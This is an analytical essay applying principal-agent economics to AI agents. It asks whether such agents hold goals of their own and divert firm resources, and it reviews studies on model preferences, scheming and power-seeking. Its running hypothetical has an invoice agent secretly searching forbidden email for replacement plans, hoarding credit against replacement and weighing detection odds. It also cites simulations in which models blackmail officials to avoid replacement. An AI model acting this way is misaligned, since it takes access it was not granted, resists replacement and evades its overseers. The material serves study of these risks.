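In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, private tasks have fixed, certain returns, and higher pay affects them only through the commission. In Kirkegaard (2020), *Contracting with private rewards*, the agent works for a principal while pursuing rewards elsewhere, such as from a second job, a renovation or a hobby, and the whole contract can change how much the agent wants from these activities. The standard model can include lost leisure in the cost of effort, but the value of that leisure usually doesn't depend on the contract.

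Kirkegaard (2015), in *Contracting with Private Rewards*, an earlier version of the paper, sets out the mathematics. The agent chooses effort on the job, a₁, and private effort, a₂. The job produces a result on which the firm can base the wage w, while the private effort produces an uncertain reward x₂ that no contract can mention. The agent's utility is

v(w, x₂) − c(a₁, a₂)

Kirkegaard assumes that wages and the private reward are substitutes, so a larger private reward makes an extra dollar of wages less valuable. He also assumes that more effort on one activity never makes effort on the other easier.

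In the standard model, a firm can lower the whole pay schedule without changing the incentive to work, until the agent would rather quit. Kirkegaard's agent finds private rewards more attractive when pay falls, so it moves effort away from the job long before it quits. The best contract may therefore pay more than the minimum needed to keep the agent, which gives the agent a rent.

Stronger incentives can also backfire. A steeper pay schedule rewards work more, but it also makes income riskier, which leads a risk-averse agent to put more effort into its private activities. If the two kinds of effort are strong substitutes, the second effect outweighs the first and the agent works less. According to Kirkegaard, when the activities are strong substitutes or the agent's alternatives to the job are poor, the best contract may have a flatter pay schedule than usual and leave the agent better off.

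Agent O from the previous section, which diverted 10 of its 100 units, illustrates how the level of pay affects diversion. If the firm gave O about 11 extra units for its own purposes, with no conditions, O would spend all of the original 100 on work, because any further unit would be worth more to it in the firm's task than in its own use. The firm would give away about 11 units to recover 10, but the example shows that a flat payment can reduce diversion without rewarding performance.

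In Kirkegaard's 2015 version, no contract can get the agent to stop private effort altogether if the marginal cost of that effort starts at zero.

Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, describe cases in which a firm should not try to stop its employees from doing private business. The English East India Company kept employees in Asia, more than seven months away by sea, to buy textiles, tea and pepper, and paid them low, flat wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result implies a strict ban on private business, yet the company actively encouraged its employees to trade on their own account. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu explain that the private trade depended on the job. An employee who neglected the company's business risked dismissal, which would have cut him off from its resources and greatly reduced what he could earn from private trade.

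Their formal model reaches a similar conclusion through reputation. Output depends on effort and ability, and nobody knows the agent's ability in advance. If outsiders also pay for ability, an agent who may take outside work later has an extra reason to do well now. In survey data on US faculty from 1998–99, professors who spent more time on research earned more from consulting and speaking, but less from their own businesses and from legal or medical services. Research time tended to conflict with time on outside work only for the second group of activities.

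A private activity can therefore strengthen incentives if its rewards grow when the agent does the firm's job well. An AI agent that searched company email for its own purposes would have some reason to keep its invoice work presentable, because it would lose access to the email if the firm replaced it. But the agent may be able to avoid getting caught with much less care than it would take to check every line.

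### What people do when supervision is weak

These models show that agents could divert resources, but not how often they do. The best-known evidence on weakly supervised managers points towards rest.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Baker explains that economists think these laws entrench managers who often put their own interests before those of shareholders. Managers who no longer feared a takeover could do more of what they wanted, so their behaviour should reveal what that was. A company falls under the corporate law of the state where it is incorporated, even if its factories are elsewhere, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories whose owners had the new protection with factories in the same area whose owners did not.

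Companies protected from takeovers opened fewer new factories and closed fewer old ones. If their managers had wanted to build empires, the companies should have opened more. Wages rose, especially for white-collar staff, while productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may prefer a quiet life, in which they avoid hard decisions about closures, new projects and pay. Later research on the same kind of law found that wages and overheads rose only in industries with little competition, and that investment did not change.

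This is evidence against one kind of diversion, the use of company money for expansion. It is weaker evidence for leisure in the strict sense of idleness for its own sake. The data describe factories, not what managers did with the time and attention they saved. A manager who avoids a fight over wages might use the time to rest or to run a yacht club. Shareholders also paid for the higher wages, so managers may have been buying themselves pleasant relations with staff, which Jensen and Meckling list among the perquisites. Caution could produce part of the same pattern, since opening a factory risks a manager's career.

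In *Empty Labor* (2014), the Swedish sociologist Roland Paulsen studies the part of the working day that employees spend on private activities, which he calls empty labour. He cites statistics suggesting that it averages about two hours a day. Some of it is involuntary, because the job doesn't provide enough work to fill the hours. The rest is mostly diversion in the sense used here, although people who shop online at their desks may do so as much to escape a tedious job as to get the shopping done.

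People's leisure choices also suggest that they aren't simply avoiding exertion. Kirkegaard cites a 2017 study by Bryson and MacKerron in which the leisure activities that made people happiest, such as gardening, hiking and hobbies, all involved physical or mental exertion. Watching television ranked much lower.

The human evidence therefore doesn't settle how much shirking is rest and how much is diversion. Senior managers seem to avoid trouble, employees use working time for private purposes, and the East India Company's servants ran businesses on the side. AI agents may not want a quiet life or time to shop, so this evidence doesn't give a rate of diversion for them.

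### What carries over to an AI agent

The idea of limited attention carries over best to AI agents. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee can always work a little longer at a rising effort cost. An AI agent with a nightly token budget has a hard limit instead, and if it has no effort cost, higher pay need not change how much of its capacity it uses in total. Pay then works only by getting the agent to move capacity from private tasks to the firm's work. If the firm could block all the private tasks, it would not need to pay a commission, as long as the agent did what the firm preferred whenever it was indifferent.

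The case for permitting private tasks applies less well to AI agents. A firm tolerates personal calls partly because an employee who can make them will accept a lower wage. An AI agent that draws no wage cannot offer that saving, so the firm loses p on each diverted unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's rule about average values then implies that the firm should block every private task it can block cheaply, except where the private activity improves the work, as it did at the East India Company.

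Risk aversion is a doubtful assumption for software, since there is no general reason for an AI agent to prefer a certain reward to a gamble with the same average. Much of the theory holds without it. Holmstrom and Tirole assume that everyone is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom say that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, because other measurement problems can limit incentives in the same way, such as an agent wasting resources on manipulating the performance measure. That seems a more natural worry with AI than a dislike of variable pay. Kirkegaard's warning about steep incentives depends on risk aversion, so it may not apply to AI agents. His point about the level of pay requires only that pay and private rewards are substitutes, as they would be if the firm paid the agent in compute.

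The models' limits on wealth also need rethinking for AI agents. Holmstrom and Tirole's entrepreneur can't end up with less than nothing, so the lenders can reward success but can't fine him for failure, which is why he earns a rent. An AI agent usually has no money to lose, but no law or bank balance limits how bad an outcome can be by its own standards. Suppose the firm could respond to a flawed close with something the agent valued at minus $60, such as the loss of promised compute, and gave it $30 after a clean one. The gap would still be $90, so the agent would still work carefully, but its average reward would be (2/3)·30 − (1/3)·60 = 0, and the rent would disappear. Whether a firm can do this depends on what the agent cares about.

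The same uncertainty makes it harder to choose restrictions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume a known, finite list of private tasks, so the employer only has to decide which to ban. Employers can guess this list fairly easily for human employees, because they know from their own lives what people might rather be doing. A firm that wants to restrict an AI agent first has to work out which goals, if any, the agent would pursue.

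## When an AI agent can be said to have goals of its own

People use the word "goal" for at least four things when they discuss an AI agent, and the wholesaler's invoice agent could have all four. The finance director has instructed it to match every invoice line against the purchase order. Before that, a developer trained the underlying model to earn high scores from human raters or automatic tests. The training may have left the model with stable preferences, so that it consistently picks one kind of option over another in different settings. And the agent may pursue an end against its instructions, for example by searching the company's email for plans to replace it after the director has told it to stay out of it.

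The argument for diversion works only if the agent has a goal that gives it a reason to hold capacity back from the invoices. Some of these goals give it one, and others only appear to.

### What each kind of goal costs

An instruction expresses what the principal wants, so an agent that uses capacity to follow it is not diverting that capacity. Instructions can still compete for capacity. If the director also asks for reminder letters to late payers, the tokens the agent uses on the letters are not available for the invoices. But the firm bears that opportunity cost, and it can change how the agent divides its tokens by changing the instructions.

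An agent no longer receives a training score once it is at work, so reading an invoice carefully can't lower its score. It may not still want a high score, just as a clerk who learned bookkeeping for the exam marks may no longer want marks. Training could give a model a lasting desire for scores or praise, but we would need the same evidence for that preference as for any other. We also can't tell from the score what a model will go on to do. Hadfield and Koh compare the score to an incomplete contract, and they mention an experiment in which a model trained to write code with security holes also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

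A stable preference creates an opportunity cost only if the agent has to spend capacity to satisfy it and would give up some of its work to do so. Many preferences don't meet these conditions. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models have strong and reproducible preferences among numbers, baby names and fictional cities. A model that prefers one name to another can write the one it prefers without neglecting any other task.

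The clearest source of an opportunity cost is a goal that the agent really pursues against its instructions. The best evidence of a goal, in the sense that matters here, is what the agent will give up for it. Opening a forbidden mailbox once could be a mistake. If the agent keeps going back, and leaves invoices unchecked to do so, the mailbox is evidently worth something to it.

### An experiment with a known opportunity cost

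Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which agents have to give something up to help each other. Each of two AI agents owns a case with four options, whose values it can see. One option is unsafe, but the owner can't tell which. In a sample case the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the option worth 13 is unsafe, so the owner should choose the one worth 8. To learn this, the owner needs the other agent to spend its turn on a query and then post a warning.

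An agent that doesn't query can answer an easy question about its own case instead, such as which option has the lowest value, and earn 0.35. Querying means giving up that reward and paying a fee k, which is 0.10 in the standard version. A correct final choice adds 0.15, and the team earns another 0.50 if both agents choose correctly. The private cost of a query is therefore

κ = k + w·ℓ

where w is the 0.35 reward and ℓ, between 0 and 1, is how much of it the agent could have obtained. With the standard fee and a question the agent can certainly answer, κ is 0.45. Malenfant calls the whole sum an opportunity cost. By the definitions used here, only w·ℓ is one. The agent pays k whatever else it could have done with its turn, so k behaves like an effort cost.

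To isolate the agent's choice, Malenfant replaced its partner with a script. A query now always led to team success, the easy question always ruled it out, and the agent's own final choice was correct either way. Malenfant also varied α, the agent's share of the team reward. With two agents, that share is worth 2 × α × 0.50, or simply α, so querying pays when α is above

α* = 0.35 + k

At a fee of 0.10, an agent that cares only about its own payoff should start to query once its share passes 45%. Each model made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of fee and share. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

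| Model | Mean error in switching point | Queries when α is 0.05 too low | Queries when α is 0.05 above α* | Queries in all privately losing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | no switch | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | no switch | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

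The version with no fee is the cleanest test of opportunity cost, because an agent that makes a query gives up only the reward it could have had instead. The predicted switching point in this version is 0.35. Sol switched at 0.330, Opus at 0.318 and Nemotron at 0.373.

These results show that some models can accurately weigh an opportunity cost when they have one, but the experimenters assigned the payoffs, so the results don't show that the models have goals of their own. Malenfant told each agent what every action would earn it and asked it to maximize its private payoff. Sol and Nemotron did the arithmetic and followed the instruction. They could not exchange the points for anything, and nothing suggests that either model would have pursued points without being told about them.

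Fable, Muse and Opus often gave up the payoff they had been told to pursue, although all three answered correctly every time they were asked separately which action had the higher payoff. When asked for a one-line reason, Fable typically acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. In one case it wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Malenfant warns against treating such statements as proof of what caused the choice. Still, a model that knowingly gives up some of its payoff for an end its instructions left out comes closer to having a goal of its own than a model that maximizes assigned points.

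Two details make this concern for the other agent's safety look less like a settled goal. First, if Opus were weighing its own payoff against the other agent's safety, it should query less often as its loss from querying grows. Yet it queried in only 14.8% of cases where the loss was smallest, and in 46.3% of losing cases overall. Opus seems more to be following a rule triggered by an obvious conflict than making a trade-off. Second, Fable's behaviour changed when it played the full game with another AI agent instead of a script. Its query rate in the full game was 55.6% with no fee, 5.6% at a fee of 0.15 and zero at 0.40. Fable may have cared about the other agent in both versions but doubted that a warning would help in the full game, where its information rarely led to a correct choice. Or its concern for safety may have depended on the script making the harm certain.

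The game also shows that a score can reveal little about what an agent has learned. Malenfant used an automatic procedure to rewrite Muse's prompts to improve its score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3% of opportunities. In that version of the game, the most valuable option was always the unsafe one, and Muse's new instructions were to avoid it without asking. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. An agent that queried every time could also have reached 100% in the original game, so the team's success rate alone would not have distinguished that agent from Muse with its new prompts.

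### Preferences that models bring with them

Researchers looking for goals that experimenters did not supply have mostly asked models to choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They concluded that large language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that go beyond repeating biases in their training data. If so, the private value v in the earlier formulas would describe something real. Hadfield and Koh take the result seriously but note that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) have challenged the idea that models' preferences are stable.

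A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do either a short version of a task or a long one with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At equal output length, models were usually more likely to pick the short version for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) calls tedium the largest known preference in this line of research.

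This finding counts against the assumption that software has no effort cost. A model that chose ten temperatures over twenty had no other use for the tokens it saved. An agent that holds back without a better alternative is behaving like agent E, who found work unpleasant, rather than agent O, who had a private use for its capacity. The models may have avoided long lists for another reason, such as the greater chance of mistakes. But if the aversion is real, blocking an invoice agent's private projects would not make it read the four-hundredth invoice as closely as the first.

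Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to showing an opportunity cost. They let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to write questions that would draw out similar answers. Nearly every model preferred these 20 questions to all nine categories of question that people had asked on Quora. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure"-seeking and argue that training objectives don't easily explain it. Answering the questions still takes tokens, so the behavior is a better candidate for diversion than for leisure in the sense of leaving capacity idle.

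However, the preference for leisure questions may be partly a preference for good prose. A language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written prompts. The models were also allowed to choose, so their choices don't show that an agent would neglect an assigned task, such as processing an invoice, to get to a question it prefers.

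*Social Priors* describes a way to separate liking a kind of work from wanting its results. The same task appears in several versions that differ only in who benefits. In some, the result helps a user or somebody else, in another the model works only to please itself, and in another nobody reads the result. A model that merely enjoyed writing metaphors would choose them in every version, while the choices of a model with a purpose should depend on who benefits.

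Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect how well models work. They used the choices of seven models to infer how each ranked outcomes, including policies and numbers of lives saved in various countries. The rankings were coherent and predicted 94.4% of choices not used to infer them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt sometimes promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked highly, and sometimes one it ranked low.

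Promising models a better outcome did not detectably improve their work. Judges who didn't know which promise a model had received preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they had room to improve.

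This is strong evidence against inferring a motive from a ranking, but weaker evidence against diversion. The experiment offered a reward for work but gave the models no other use for effort they held back, and they may not have believed in the sponsor. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results suggests that models sometimes do hold back. When success would supposedly fund something harmful, judges preferred the resulting work to work from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, so this may be a learned aversion rather than a goal. But it reduced the quality of the work, which the models' own rankings did not.

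A model's choices when it faces consequences seem to be a better guide to its goals than its statements. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices among actions with uncertain outcomes, and these estimates predicted later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did.

### What agents do with unassigned time

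If an agent had goals of its own, we might expect to see them when it has no assigned work. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in repeated cycles, with lasting memory and a way to message an operator. It reports "spontaneous meta-cognitive patterns", which roughly means that the agents started thinking about thinking.

This behaviour may not have been entirely spontaneous. The researchers told the agents that they could do what they wanted, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Each agent also received its final response from one cycle as a private note in the next. An agent that spent its time examining its own thoughts was therefore doing roughly what the set-up encouraged. Wang and colleagues used a less suggestive set-up, telling models that they had some free time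 and giving them a fresh computing environment with web search and up to ten turns. The models used the time differently, although their preferences among questions were very similar.

An agent can also appear self-directed because of how the product was designed. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Without an explicit task, it selected jobs, carried them out and corrected its own mistakes. But it chose those jobs from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement, and its developers had ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes. Someone who saw only the unsupervised activity could easily mistake these routines for goals of the agent's own.

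None of these agents diverted anything, because they had permission to use the time. How an employee spends a day off may hint at what he would do with company time, but it doesn't show that he would take any.

### Real dispositions or artefacts of a role

A goal that changes with the wording of a prompt is hardly the agent's own, and several results from 2026 suggest that models' preferences are not very unified. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. The models sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single ordering could explain the pattern of these cycles, even allowing for random error, and a mixture of several orderings predicted the choices better. The study concludes that language models "may not in fact be singular but plural".

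This conflicts with the consistent rankings that Zhou and Ackerman found, perhaps because the questions were different. Wang and colleagues also report that circular preferences become rarer as models become more capable, so the problem may shrink.

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the context in which a model is deployed changes its preferences far more than rewording the question or reordering the options. Models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but their exchange rates (how much of one outcome they would accept in place of another) shifted by large factors. The exchange rates matter more for the argument about diversion, because the finance director would want to know how many checked invoices her agent would sacrifice for a given private use, and she could not work that out from a stable ranking.

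Evidence from inside the models supports the other reading. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple formula to predict a model's choice of task from its internal activity. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, altering the activity along the direction the formula had identified had a large effect on which task the model completed. The model evidently contains something that works like an evaluation and helps to cause its choices. But the paper describes these preferences as dependent on the persona, or character, that the model is playing.

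A preference can therefore be real and still be tied to a role. The wholesaler's invoice agent plays the same role every night, so a preference tied to that role would use up some of the firm's tokens every night. It would also be harder for the firm to predict, because tests on a model acting as a chat assistant might reveal little about the same model acting as an accounts clerk.

### Treating scheming models as agents with hidden interests

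Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should study AI systems with the economics of hidden interests. Their main case is scheming, which they define as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information to advance an objective that conflicts with the principal's. Some scheming is moral hazard, because the agent is already working against the principal and conceals it. When an agent instead behaves well until it has gained trust or wider access, they class this as adverse selection, the economists' term for a party hiding its type before a contract begins. They suggest that releasing a model to the public can count as the start of the contract. The distinction matters in practice because monitoring helps against hidden actions, while hidden types call for better testing before release.

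Rauba and colleagues describe scheming as a rational response when an agent has a conflicting objective, private information and some awareness of how people oversee it. That claim is plausible, but it assumes the conflicting objective. As evidence that such objectives exist, they cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They infer that models can acquire goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation.

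Whether a model's behaviour shows that it has goals of its own depends on where the goals came from. Rauba and colleagues say that a goal conflict can arise from training or from goals supplied in context. A model that blackmails someone to complete a task in its prompt is following an instruction with terrible judgement. They also report that the models behaved properly only when they faced neither a goal conflict nor a threat. If a threat alone was sometimes enough to make a model misbehave, that is better evidence of an interest in staying in service, though the model might also have been playing the role that the story seemed to require.

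Rauba and colleagues also consider the objection that language models may not be rational in the economist's sense. They reply that developers explicitly train these systems to optimize objective functions, so the assumption of rationality suits them better than it suits people. But an agent trained to optimize a score does not necessarily have a goal of its own. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and habits can produce that behaviour too. Muse's successful prompts, for example, contained a rule about the most valuable option.

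### How much goal-directedness the argument needs

The first premise of the argument for diversion requires that, while at work, the agent favours some unauthorized use of capacity enough to give up some of the work for it. The agent should also respond when the firm blocks that use, as agent O did, whereas an agent that had merely drifted off the subject might not. It doesn't need feelings, a complete and consistent set of values, or the same preferences in every role.

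Even a weak goal can be enough to make an agent shirk, depending on how much the agent cares about the last part of its job. Agent O, with 100 units of capacity, diverted 10 to its private use. If that use were worth only a tenth as much to it, it would divert about 0.1 of a unit, which no firm would notice. But if checking beyond the first 60 units brought the agent no benefit, because the finance director could not see it and the agent didn't care about thoroughness for its own sake, the agent would divert the other 40 units even to the weaker use.

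Evidence up to late 2026 makes it plausible, but does not establish, that AI agents have goals of their own. Models bring real dispositions to their work, and some will forgo an assigned payoff for an end nobody assigned. Preference experiments have not yet shown a model quietly diverting capacity from a task to serve its own preference, partly because most of them permitted the model to choose. Goals that last for only one night's run would be enough for the simplest kind of diversion. To save up compute or access for later, an agent would also have to care about what happens after the run ends.

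## Why such an agent would save resources, and when it would not

Suppose the invoice agent does have a goal of its own. The argument for diversion also requires that the agent's capacity be limited and that more of it would help with the goal. The last condition would be easy to meet if, as a well-known claim in AI safety holds, almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid wasting the ones it has.

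### The claim that almost any goal needs resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this with the example of a robot that wants only to win at chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he said the robot would resist being unplugged, because an unplugged robot wins no games. It would also want more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost all goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so even this harmless goal gives it a reason to rob banks. He called such tendencies "drives", which *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

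Omohundro's robot also has a reason to use its resources efficiently. It should look for a better search algorithm early, because finding one takes resources once but benefits the robot for the rest of its life. It should also divide resources among its parts so that one more unit would add the same amount to expected utility in any of them, which Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. Agent O, from the earlier example, followed the same principle when it gave 90 units of capacity to its principal's work and kept 10 for its private use.

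The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the claim into his instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes Bostrom's 2012 definition, under which such a goal is convergent if reaching it would improve the agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". If acquiring compute is a convergent goal, the finance director can expect her agent to want more of it even if she doesn't know the agent's other goals.

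### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the world into regions. The agent values the final state of each region and adds these values up. Its resources determine which actions it can take, some actions produce more resources, and it always chooses the best plan available. An extra resource can't hurt this agent, because it can leave the resource unused. The resource has positive value if the agent's best plan includes a step that requires it.

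Some plans eventually return all the resources they use and yield more, as when an agent spends energy building solar panels that later produce more than it spent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". If one is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the resources gained would let it achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This is still true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there. By analogy, if the difference between perfect and terrible invoice checking is worth 4 to the invoice agent, and the tokens it could take from the checking are worth 10 to it elsewhere, it will take some of them.

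Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy world made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it doesn't care about a region, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it does care, it sets as many bits as it can to 1 and burns nearly all the rest. The agent leaves no region alone, which is their answer to people who expected powerful machines to leave humanity alone.

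The model makes strong assumptions. The agent finds the best plan however hard it is to find, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems rely on approximations. The agent cares only about the final state of the world, so delay in itself doesn't matter to it. The model treats other agents as part of the environment and assumes the agent can predict how that environment will react, so the agent never has to guess whether someone will catch it.

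In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked how useful a position is for goals in general, which is a slightly different question. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward the agent could obtain from there on, over many possible sets of rewards, if it always acted optimally. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent eventually settles in one state for good. If it can reach only one such state, it can expect a reward of 1/2. With two to choose from it can expect 2/3, and with three, 3/4. Each new option adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12 and the tenth 1/110.

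Their main proof relies on symmetry. Suppose going left leads to one final state and going right leads to two. For any set of rewards that makes left the better choice, swapping the reward on the left with one on the right makes right the better choice. Right is also better under some other sets of rewards, so it is better under most of them. If all three states are equally likely to have the highest reward, right is the better choice two times in three. Being shut down is like reaching a single final state, so avoiding shutdown is optimal under most sets of rewards.

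The shutdown result applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent cared only about its next reward, it would be equally likely to go left or right in Turner and colleagues' example. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents hoard resources if they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Their theorems cover only perfectly optimal behaviour, and even an optimal agent need not always seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but has only a one-in-three chance of being the best choice. Power is an average over goals, so one action can lead to more of it even though most goals favour the other.

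### Why a useful resource may not be worth pursuing

A resource can be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow remarks in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that people in many discussions infer too quickly that an agent will pursue resources because it would benefit from them.

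To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. If two options have different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires or give it more choices later. In one illustration, the chances of choosing three options that differ in how much they leave to chance are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources. The preference for leaving less to chance could even favour honest work, since secretly searching a mailbox probably has less predictable results than checking an invoice.

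Tarsney partly defends the convergence thesis. He concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. He also describes Thorstad's argument, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, that the formal results do not establish what they are meant to and give little support to worries about catastrophe.

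The invoice agent has nothing close to absolute power, and its desires weren't chosen at random, since a developer trained the underlying model and the wholesaler gave it a job. Gallow grants that training an agent for a task may well make it want to do that task, though he sets the point aside to examine Bostrom's argument. The general thesis therefore seems a weak basis for predicting what an accounts agent will do. It is better to ask what a particular resource would do for a particular goal.

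### The shadow price of capacity

The argument for diversion requires only that one more unit of capacity be worth something to this agent's own goal, not that most goals favour more compute. That value is the shadow price (v′ in the earlier formulas), which is also the opportunity cost of the last unit the agent spends on its principal's work.

The price is positive when the goal is unsatisfied, the agent has no spare capacity of that kind, and more of it would help.

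*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The shadow price uses expected utility, so a token promotes a goal if it raises the agent's expected utility from that goal. This assumes that the agent weighs chances in roughly this way, but it lets us compare what a token is worth to the agent in different uses. We can treat Gallow's billionaire example the same way. Another dollar would be worth something to the billionaire, but the time he would need to earn it is worth more.

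An agent's reason to save a resource depends on whether that resource limits what it can do. Suppose the invoice agent has ten million tokens and 50 email queries a night, and that checking the invoices properly takes eight million tokens and all 50 queries. It also wants to search for plans to replace it, and each search takes 20,000 tokens and one query. The two million spare tokens would cover 100 private searches, but every search takes a query away from the invoices. Extra tokens are therefore worth nothing to the agent, while an extra query would let it make a private search and still check the invoices properly. If the director allowed ten more queries a night, the agent could make ten such searches without neglecting the invoices, though it would still be using her tokens for something she hadn't authorized.

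### Perishable and storable resources

An agent can save only what will last. If it doesn't use an hour on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, the hour is gone. Money lasts much longer. In the accounts department, the agent might have access to all of the following:

| Resource | How long it lasts | How the agent could keep some of its value |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of GPU time | One hour | Use it to earn money or produce something lasting |
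| Space in the context window | Until the run ends | Write notes to a permanent file |
| A nightly token budget | Until morning, unless unused tokens carry over | Same as for GPU time |
| Money | Until someone spends or recovers it | Leave it in an account |
| Credentials, such as passwords | Until they expire or the firm cancels them | Keep a copy |
| Influence over staff or other agents | As long as they listen | Use it sparingly |
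| The principal's trust | Until the agent is seen to abuse it | Work well where the principal can see |

Unused tokens don't carry over to the next night, so an agent that leaves half of them unused wastes them by its own standards if it has an unfinished goal they could serve. It would do better to use them for something with a lasting benefit, such as finding a faster way to match invoices, which would free up capacity every night afterward.

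Saving a resource makes sense only if its expected value later is higher than its value now. Suppose an agent controls prepaid computing credit that is worth 1 to it today. In June the firm will decide whether to replace the agent, and the credit would then be worth 3. There is a 50% chance that the firm will leave the credit alone until then and, independently, an 80% chance that the agent will still have the same goal. The expected value of saving the credit is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the agent should save it. If the firm often rewrites the agent's instructions and the chance that its goal survives falls to 50%, the expected value of saving is only 0.75, and the agent should spend the credit now.

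Omohundro and Bostrom would expect the agent to protect its goals, which would keep that percentage high. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent that saves for its future self needs some other reason to expect that self to want the same things, such as a preference that training has made stable.

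Resources can also accumulate without any agent wanting to save them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) models AIs programmed to put a fixed amount of what they produce into hardware and the rest into goods for people. The hardware runs more AIs, so an AI is fully aligned only if the AIs it installs are aligned too. Szentes warns that this feedback can distort the use of resources more and more until the distortion is out of control, and compares the process to natural selection. A firm that kept copying whichever agent built up the largest reserves might get a similar result, even if none of its agents had goals beyond their instructions.

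### Why an agent might protect its principal's trust

The invoice agent earns trust by doing its job. If the director trusts it, she may give it access to more systems, check its work less often and let it approve larger payments. An agent with its own goals may value all of this and so have its own reason to check invoices well.

Suppose a night of diversion is worth 10 to the agent and losing its access would cost it 500. If the chance of detection is p, diversion costs it 500p on average, so the agent gains from diverting only if

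500p < 10

or p is below 2%. If the director could also undo whatever the agent had gained that night, the threshold would be slightly lower, at about 1.96%.

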